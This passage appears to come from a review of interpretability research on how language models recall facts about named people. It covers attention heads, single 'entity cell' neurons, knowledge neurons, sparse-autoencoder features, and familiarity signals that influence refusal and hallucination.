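The later attention heads are easier to understand. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied them mainly in Pythia 2.8B with 106 handwritten prompts. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Each logit is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could measure how much each head raised the logit of each possible answer, and whether that contribution came from the name or from the question.

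Some attention heads read mainly from the name and promote attributes of the person, whatever the question is. For example, they promote "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the question and promote any answer of the right type. After "plays the sport of", they promote golf and baseball along with football for any athlete. A third group of heads does both, and the MLPs at the end of the prompt also promote answers of the right type. The correct answer scores highest because the name and the question both add to its score.

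The following logits for "Tom Brady plays the sport of" are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | From the name | From the question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| golf | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| baseball | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| quarterback | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The name alone would favour "quarterback", and the question alone would favour "golf". Together they favour "football". If these were the only four candidates, it would get

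$$\frac{e^{6.0}}{e^{6.0}+e^{3.5}+e^{3.4}+e^{3.2}} \approx 0.82$$

or 82% of the probability. The real model's ranking is consistent with such a sum. Chughtai and colleagues report that "football" came first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. Even Gisele Bündchen, Brady's former wife, came 35th in the whole vocabulary, although the prompt has nothing to do with marriage.

The question contributes generic knowledge about what counts as a sport, which applies equally to every athlete. The name contributes knowledge that is more specific to Brady, though not entirely, because "quarterback" and "football" go together for every other quarterback too. An unfamiliar name would add little, so the model would have a plausible sport but no evidence for it. This may be how the steered model in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment invented facts about Wilson Brown.

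If the account is right, the two kinds of knowledge are partly separate in this last step. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by patching activations into the heads that read mainly from the question. Performance did not fall on average, so those heads evidently don't depend on who the athlete is. The separation is less clear for the heads that read from both the name and the question, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between their groups of heads are somewhat arbitrary. They also didn't measure how much each mechanism matters overall.

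### Do newer models work the same way?

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that every language model it tested recalls facts at the same two sites, in the early layers at the tokens of the name and in the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. Newer studies disagree more about which components recall facts, and whether a fact has one location at all.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the largest effect, as in the older studies. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention had more effect than the MLPs.

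The evidence for Qwen is mixed. A second test corrupted the attention output again after the restoration, but this barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues argue that this test doesn't suppress attention well enough, and a third test, which blocked the attention output, supported their conclusion. But attention also brings the first name to the surname's position, so restoring attention could help the model recognize the name even if the MLPs store the facts.

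A more basic challenge comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), which studied 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers froze the vectors at Merkel's name after a given layer and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Averaged across the facts, this layer was between the fourth and fifth of 32 in Llama and about the eighth of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier findings that the lookup finishes early.

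The researchers then searched for layers the model didn't need. They replaced the input to a layer with the corresponding vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", that layer wasn't necessary for processing Merkel's name. Recalling most facts required several layers, but not always consecutive ones. In Qwen, 79% of the routes from name to fact skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama.

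For about 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use these backup routes in normal operation. Still, disabling one route to a fact about Merkel may not remove the fact.

The same study looked for the point at which a model has identified the person. It copied vectors from the name's last token into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model could write out the full name from them. This worked at one or more layers for only 13% of names in Llama and 9% in Qwen. These low rates are some evidence against the idea that the models first identify a person, such as Angela Merkel, and then look up facts about her. They aren't conclusive, because a model could have an internal code for Merkel that it can't turn back into her name, like the scrambled codes in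 hash and lookup.

### Recalling someone the prompt doesn't name

Some prompts refer to a person without naming them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) calls Lennon the bridge entity, and each of the two facts is a hop.

The three-step account suggests why a two-hop question like this should be hard. Early layers look up facts at the end of a name, but this prompt doesn't contain the name "John Lennon". By the time the model has identified Lennon as the performer, the computation has passed the layers that would normally look up his wife. Lennon is also the answer to the first hop but the subject of the second, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that models represent a name differently as an output than as an input.

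*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this account. In the model it studied, layer 5 marked the transition between the hops, and the probability of the final answer began to rise only after that layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, found that at the last token the final answer was often easier to read than the bridge entity, even in shallow layers. This suggests that the context can bring up "Yoko Ono" before the model has fully identified Lennon.

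A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge entity, because the model may have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together in many documents. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

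*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) proposes checking a model's internal recall on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the model completes this prompt by first recalling Stevie Wonder, then strengthening that recall should bring its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him.

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, among others. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. So a model may be able to recall each fact about a person separately but not combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

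Recent models are much better at combining real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. One question asks for the day of the month on which the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1966 was born, so the model has to identify a person the question doesn't name. In other questions, the unnamed link is a chemical element or a US state. The test is designed so that guessing the most common answer succeeds less than 5% of the time.

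| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off and the test had to use a workaround. Gemini and Opus both did better when the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Gemini's two-hop score, for example, rose from 46% to 60%. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

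In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage roughly four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One question requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and Sol in 30% of its attempts. The comparison used only 24 prompts, but Subramani made up many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

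Astra is a looped transformer, so it runs its vectors through some of its layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this gives it several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. If so, the model could identify a person on the first pass and look up facts about them on the second, much as if the prompt had named them. Nobody has yet confirmed this by looking inside the model.

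## Single neurons tied to one name in Qwen2.5-7B

Language models look up many facts about a person in their early layers, at the last token of the name. This lookup could involve thousands of neurons or depend on a single neuron that responds to that person. Yona and colleagues searched for such single neurons, which they call entity cells, in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. They found single neurons that can switch on or off the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama and some other people. It is less clear whether these neurons represent people or just words, and whether they contain any of the facts.

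### The search for stable neurons

The search covered 48 people, 82 places, 6 organizations and 64 other entities, mostly films and television series. For each entity, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Only the requested attribute changes between these prompts, so a neuron that tracks the person should respond about equally to each one.

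Some neurons are more active than others on any text. To make them comparable, the team measured each neuron on 399 generic prompts, subtracted its average there and divided by its standard deviation. With *z* as this normalized activation, the stability score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it can't be zero.

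Suppose neuron A has activations of 9 and 11 on two prompts about Trump, while neuron B has 4 and 20. Neuron A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 10²/1 = 100. Neuron B has a higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 12²/8 = 18. Neuron A would therefore be the better candidate for a Trump cell.

For 99% of entities, the neuron with the highest score in the whole model was in the first six layers, numbered 0 to 5, although nothing in the method favours early layers.

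One weakness of the score is that the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A third neuron with activations of 2.00 and 2.01 would score about 800, far above neuron A, although it responds much more weakly. The model has roughly half a million MLP neurons, so some will give nearly equal values by chance. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable. The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to other entities, so the case for entity cells depends mostly on intervention experiments.

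### Blocking and restoring recall

The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors stepping down from 1 (no change) to −3. At −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 top neurons, 131 passed a similar test, which required recall to drop substantially for the matching entity without the model breaking down in general.

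This shows that the neuron can affect recall of Obama without affecting recall of Trump. Yona and colleagues also conclude that the model needs the neuron, but the evidence for that is weaker. A factor of zero would silence the neuron, whereas a factor of −3 makes it add the opposite of its usual vector at three times the strength, which could cancel information about Obama from other neurons.

The second experiment tested whether the neuron is enough to bring the facts back. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's vector at X to the average vector for all entities, and then set the entity cell's activation to

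$$a = m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where *m* is the cell's average activation across entities, *v* is its activation for the person in question, and α sets the strength.

When the prompt contained the real name, the model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens (pass@5). On these 109 questions, injecting the right cell gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time. Injecting the average vector alone gave a correct answer 1.8% of the time, as did injecting another entity's cell, so generic guesses can't explain the result. Of the 79 entities in this test, 41 passed with a single neuron, and allowing more neurons added only one entity.

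However, the average vector already represents some entity, so the cell only has to move it towards a particular one. The researchers also tried nine values of α for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best. If a cell's average activation were 0.5 and its activation for Obama were 4.5, an α of 1 would restore the normal 4.5, but an α of 200 would give 800.5. Success at such a strength would be poor evidence of what the cell does in normal use. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α this way may make the results look too good, and suggest repeating the test with one fixed value.

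### People or words?

The strongest evidence that the neurons track identity comes from changing how the name is written. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led the search to the same neuron. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. These variants have different tokens, so the neurons can't simply be detecting one fixed string.

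However, in the full list of 200 neurons, Helen of Troy has the same top neuron as the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as Madrid. The researchers measured activations at the last token of the name, and in both pairs the two names end in the same word. Conversely, "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" refer to the same figure, so a neuron that tracked the individual should respond to both, but the two names have different top neurons.

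Other entries fit the identity account better. George Washington, George W. Bush and George VI each have their own top neuron, and so do Muhammad and Muhammad Ali. Perhaps the neurons respond to a word's meaning across spellings and scripts, and this often singles out one person because few people share the name. One test would be whether Obama's neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, who shares his surname.

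The results for people are also weaker than the headline figure. Only 26 of the 48 "person" entries (54%) passed the ablation test, compared with 69% of the other entities. Those 26 include the gods Krishna, Rama and Thor, the bare first names David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter, and "Prince", which is also an ordinary word. The other 17 clearly name an individual, such as Abraham Lincoln, Edgar Allan Poe or Will Smith. Some famous people failed the test, including George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali.

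### Other language models

Yona and colleagues repeated the search on six other models. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the cells in place, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the two models share almost all of their training.

Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, also has its top neurons mostly in early layers. Only 42 entities both passed the ablation test and had a question the model could answer from the real name. For these entities, injecting the right neuron beat the controls less consistently than in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison of Obama with Trump was also noisy, so the researchers illustrated the ablation effect with London and Paris. In models from other developers, the top neurons were often deeper and the effects weaker. In the table, an injection is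 successful if it restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly beats both controls.

| Model | Entities passing ablation (of 200) | Of these, passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo does well on injection, but reversing its Obama cell also damaged recall about Trump. In these four models, changing the form of a name also changed the top neuron at least half the time. Entity cells may therefore be peculiar to how the Qwen models learned, or the other models may use several neurons for the same function, which a search for single neurons would miss.

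Qwen2.5-7B can't have a separate early neuron for every person it has information about, because its first six layers have about 114,000 MLP neurons, which also process every other kind of word.

### Access without storage

The Obama neuron could control access to facts about him without storing them. Similarly, removing a book's card from a library catalogue makes the book hard to find, even though the card contains none of the book's text.

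An MLP neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, and only the strength varies. Obama's neuron therefore writes in the same direction whether the prompt asks about his wife or his birthplace, so later components have to pick out the relevant answer. The vector could already contain "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" added together, in which case the neuron stores facts. Or it could contain only a code for Obama, which the MLPs in later layers expand into facts.

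Both possibilities would explain the results of the ablation and injection experiments. Yona and colleagues favour the second and describe the cells as a kind of vocabulary of entities that gives access to facts stored elsewhere. The cells' location supports this, since Geva and colleagues found that related words build up at a name over many later layers. A more direct test would be to inject Obama's cell at X and then disable the later MLPs at that position. If the model could still name his wife, the fact would probably be in the cell's own output.

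The researchers tried to change only the model's answer about Obama's spouse. They used an optimizer to find a new vector to add at the neuron's layer, instead of adjusting the neuron itself, and penalized the vector for disturbing six other facts, such as his birth in Hawaii. Changing the strength of one neuron could hardly do this, because it would affect every fact that depends on that neuron.

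The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's work on Pythia 2.8B. Ablating a neuron that gives access to the facts about Michael Jordan should affect all of those facts together, but when the team ablated neurons one at a time, the effects on different facts were almost unrelated. Pythia may have no such neuron for Jordan, or other neurons may take over when it is ablated.

The distinction matters when trying to make a model forget a person. If the neuron is only an access point, disabling it leaves the facts in the weights, where a description such as "the 44th president" might still retrieve them.

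### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Researchers had already argued about access and storage over an earlier proposal. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to individual facts instead of entities. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model from Google that fills in blanks in sentences. To find out how much a neuron contributes to an answer, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability *P* of the right answer:

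$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43.

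In one example, they found three neurons for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding. These were active on "Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai in November 1989", but not on a sentence about him being shown a red card while playing for Shanghai Shenhua. An entity cell for Cao should respond to both sentences. Since both also mention Shanghai, the neurons seem to respond to the birthplace relation.

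Some of these neurons are tied more to the relation than to the person. Two facts of the same type, such as two people's birthplaces, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts of different types. When Dai and colleagues erased the 20 neurons that appeared most often among birthplace facts, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 107% on birthplaces and by only 1% on other relations. The erasure covered birthplaces in general, so it affected generic knowledge at least as much as anything specific to Cao. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such neurons in newer models too. Disabling more of them damaged more facts, and the neurons that mattered varied from fact to fact.

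There are three criticisms of the claim that knowledge neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. The method found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", as clearly as it had found neurons for facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Editing knowledge neurons for facts produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. Their results don't rule out that facts are among those patterns, but they show that the method finds influential neurons for almost anything.

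A second problem is that the search returns different neurons for different phrasings of the same fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Knowledge Localization*. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under all three search methods they tried. For these facts, only about 3% of the neurons turned up for more than one phrasing. Erasing the neurons for one phrasing rarely erased the answer to the others (a score of 0.04, where 1 is complete success). Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40, but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also reports that separate groups of neurons can each express the same fact.

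Entity cells avoid some of this criticism because Yona and colleagues measured them at the name rather than at the answer position, and looked specifically for neurons that stay active when the question changes. Still, results from two prompts are weak evidence that the neurons stay active across questions.

Finally, a neuron can be influential for reasons unrelated to any particular fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the search in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh compares these neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic but don't contain the destinations. This was one layer of one small model, and Dai and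 colleagues had found almost no overlap between the neurons for unrelated facts in BERT, so the criticism may not apply to other models.

### Features for named people

A search for single neurons would miss a person represented by a direction that spans many neurons. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that mentions of the same entity form groups. Its method used the model's whole vectors and didn't require anyone to have a dedicated neuron. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the directions of individual people.

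In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, among others. These features respond to descriptions of the person and relevant historical context as well as the name. In this respect they resemble CLIP's Trump neuron more than a detector for one string of letters.

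Few features of any kind match a single neuron. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated with the feature above 0.3. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) compared the effects of features and neurons on factual answers in Gemma 2. Ablating one highly active feature reduced the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron. The comparison favours features somewhat, because a feature in the residual stream can combine the output of many earlier neurons. Removing a feature also required replacing the model's vector with the SAE's imperfect copy, which may itself make the model's answers worse.

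The names that researchers give to features can also mislead. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their person features with the texts that activate them most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to this practice, arguing that for the team's best-known feature, the Golden Gate Bridge, the text is usually unrelated to the bridge when the feature is active. The same might be true of the Thatcher feature at low activations.

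Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists a feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with the automatically generated label "mentions of the name 'Barack Obama'". Another feature, in the same model's last layer, raises the probability of "Trump", "Obama", "Putin", "Macron" and "Biden", so it seems to represent political leaders in general.

A feature can be selective for a name that refers to nobody in particular. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a small SAE on GPT-2 with sentences in which one person gives something to another. Some features were much more active when a certain first name belonged to the recipient than when it belonged to the giver. These names have no biography, so the features can't be retrieving facts about a person. The paper also warns that such selectivity doesn't show that the model uses a feature.

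Whether a person gets a feature depends partly on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their largest SAE had about 12 million. If the same holds for people, an SAE will have a feature for Einstein but not for most private individuals.

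Even then, the model could still know something about them. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A model may also represent something rare as a combination of broader features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Features for "dentist", "retired" and a particular town might pick out one person in the same way, as the shared-properties hypothesis predicts.

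## Features that mark a name as known or unknown

A model can't have a feature for every person, but it can have features that mark whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found two in Gemma 2, one for known names and one for unknown names. Such features influence whether a model answers a question about a person, declines to answer, or makes something up.

### Finding the features

The researchers took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 for attributes of each. For players, these were birthplace, birth date and teams. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right. The labels therefore reflect what Gemma 2 can recall, which isn't quite the same as how famous the name is.

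The researchers then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which features were active at the last token of each name. They gave every feature a separation score,

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the fractions of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active for 90 of 100 known players and 5 of 100 unknown ones. Its score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A feature that is active for every name scores 1 − 1 = 0. To find features for unknown names, they subtracted the other way round.

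They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. If the feature in the example scored 0.85 on players but only 0.10 on songs, it would rank below a feature that scored 0.60 on all four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Features in earlier layers were less reliable and more specialized in one type of entity.

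This ranking was very unlikely to pick a feature that works only for people, but there was no guarantee that a more general feature existed. The top feature for known names is active for San Francisco and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" as well as for basketball players. The top feature for unknown names is active for "Turquoise Submarine" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. These features therefore don't hold knowledge about specific people or about people in general.

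As a further check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the feature for unknown names was active more often on these titles, and the feature for known names less often. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Effects on refusal and recall

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer because it lacks information. To test whether the features influence this, Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while steering its activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question. Boosting the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every time for all four entity types. Boosting the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals.

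They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model altogether. For every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that points along the feature's direction *d*:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this change, no component could write in that direction, and the model refused much less often. Because the change adds nothing artificial to the activations, it provides better evidence than steering does that the model normally uses the direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

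The researchers found both features with SAEs trained on the base model, which has not had the chat training that teaches a model to decline. Chat training apparently connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal.

The steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own. The result can be sensitive to the steering strength. The unsteered model gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. With a moderate boost to the unknown-name feature, it responded that it had no access to such personal details. With a stronger boost, it described him as a professional soccer player, although his name came from the list of basketball players.

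The features also affect recall. Attention heads in later layers that extract attributes from a name attend more to the names of known entities. Boosting the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known entities, and boosting the known-name feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to refuse and less likely to retrieve whatever it has stored about the person.

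### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Transformer Circuits Thread*) traced a related mechanism in more detail. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they built attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features raise or lower one another's activity on a particular prompt. One prompt used an unknown name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the model continued a text about him outside the chat format, it said that he plays pickleball. In a chat, it apologized and said that it could find no record of him.

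The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any chat switch them on, so refusal seems to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens them. Features that respond to the word "sport" push the model to name a sport, but too weakly to prevent the apology.

For Michael Jordan, features related to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the default "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". An advantage of this default is that the model doesn't need to detect what the names it has never seen have in common. It can treat every name as unknown until something marks it as known.

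Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer questions about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

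The account also suggests how a real error could arise. When the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

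The model did refuse when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known author, and none of the "known answer" features were active. Boosting them made it invent an answer for him as well. The model seems to have treated recognizing Karpathy as the same as knowing one of his papers, and then guessed a plausible one based on his field.

An informal replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, produced mixed results. It identified 4,697 features that were active on a prompt about Jordan but not on the same prompt about Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt.

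| Strength of the added features | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |

This doesn't isolate familiarity, because the features active only for Jordan could include some that represent basketball. In Haiku, by contrast, boosting the general features produced a random sport, as expected if they contain no facts.

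The replication also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Ablating them reduced the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by 1.8%, less than ablating random features did. The comparison is unfair because the random sets were larger, with 535 features each. Gemma's base model also doesn't refuse by default, so the known-entity features had no refusal to suppress.

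### A switch or a quantity?

A name can be more or less familiar, and Karpathy's weak signal suggests that the features may reflect this. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested the idea on 1,440 names of Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each of the four groups had 300 real names, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented ones.

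Brzezinka trained a probe for each of twelve models to separate popular entities from invented ones. Each probe used the model's activations at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model began its answer. Brzezinka then compared each probe's scores for the real entities with their page views using the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation).

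In models trained extensively on Polish, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it was at most 0.11. Size can't explain the difference, because the correlation for Qwen3 stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the Polish models also have published versions from before their Polish training, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Before Polish training | After Polish training |
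|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 8B | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Training the probe on popular entities partly tied its score to popularity. But Brzezinka used the same method for every model, so this can't explain why the Polish-trained models did better.

A probe could also distinguish real entities from invented ones in the largest Gemma and Qwen models. Given a random pair of one real and one invented entity, it scored the real one higher about 86% to 87% of the time, compared with 93% for the largest model of the Polish Bielik family. Some of this may come from the spelling of the names, since a classifier given only their letters reached 79%. For Polish names, familiarity looks closer to all-or-nothing in Gemma and Qwen, while in Bielik it varies by degree. The same Gemma model might represent more degrees of familiarity for American basketball players.

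Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity affects refusal in Gemma-4-12B, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The steering direction was the model's average activation for the well-known athletes minus its average for the other two groups.

| Athletes | Steered towards | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | Unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | Familiar | 73% | 0% |

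The refusal rate rose or fell steadily as steering grew stronger. When the model stopped refusing, it wrote fluent biographies for unknown names. Random directions of the same length made the text incoherent and never produced refusals, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

However, the direction may also reflect a name's popularity or appearance, not just its familiarity. Brzezinka computed it from the same athletes used in the test, and the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own judgement of a name normally does.

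Gemma's refusals also depended on the type of entity. In a separate test on the new dataset, it refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as extra caution about biographies. If so, the familiarity signal applies to entities in general, while the decision to refuse depends on general knowledge of what a person is. Questions about cities may also be easier to answer, because "a town in Poland" could be correct even for a place the model has never encountered.

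### Familiar people, wrong facts

A familiar name does not guarantee a correct answer. Brzezinka's companion study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), asked four Bielik models about 42 well-known Polish athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Each model answered five times per athlete. Another language model judged the answers twice, once strictly and once with more tolerance for omissions. A model's answers about an athlete counted as correct only if all five passed.

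| Model | Known vs invented athletes (probe) | Correct, strict judge | Correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a known athlete above an invented one. The score was already nearly perfect in the smallest model, which described no athlete fully correctly according to the strict judge. Small models often identified a person correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also failed answers cut off by a length limit, so its figures somewhat exaggerate the number of invented facts.

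Among the well-known athletes, the familiarity signals separated right answers from wrong ones poorly and inconsistently. Probes did best on the 11B model, but only nine athletes counted as wrong for that model, and Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive. Familiarity signals are more useful across the full range of popularity. In the larger Polish dataset, they helped predict errors by the largest Bielik and Qwen models even after Brzezinka accounted for page views. They can therefore help identify people about whom a model knows almost nothing, but they are of little help in determining which facts the model has right about a famous person.

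The Bielik models also almost never acted on the familiarity signal, with only two refusals among 2,520 answers about known, obscure and invented athletes. A model can evidently have a strong familiarity signal and still answer almost every question.

### Does misplaced familiarity cause hallucination?

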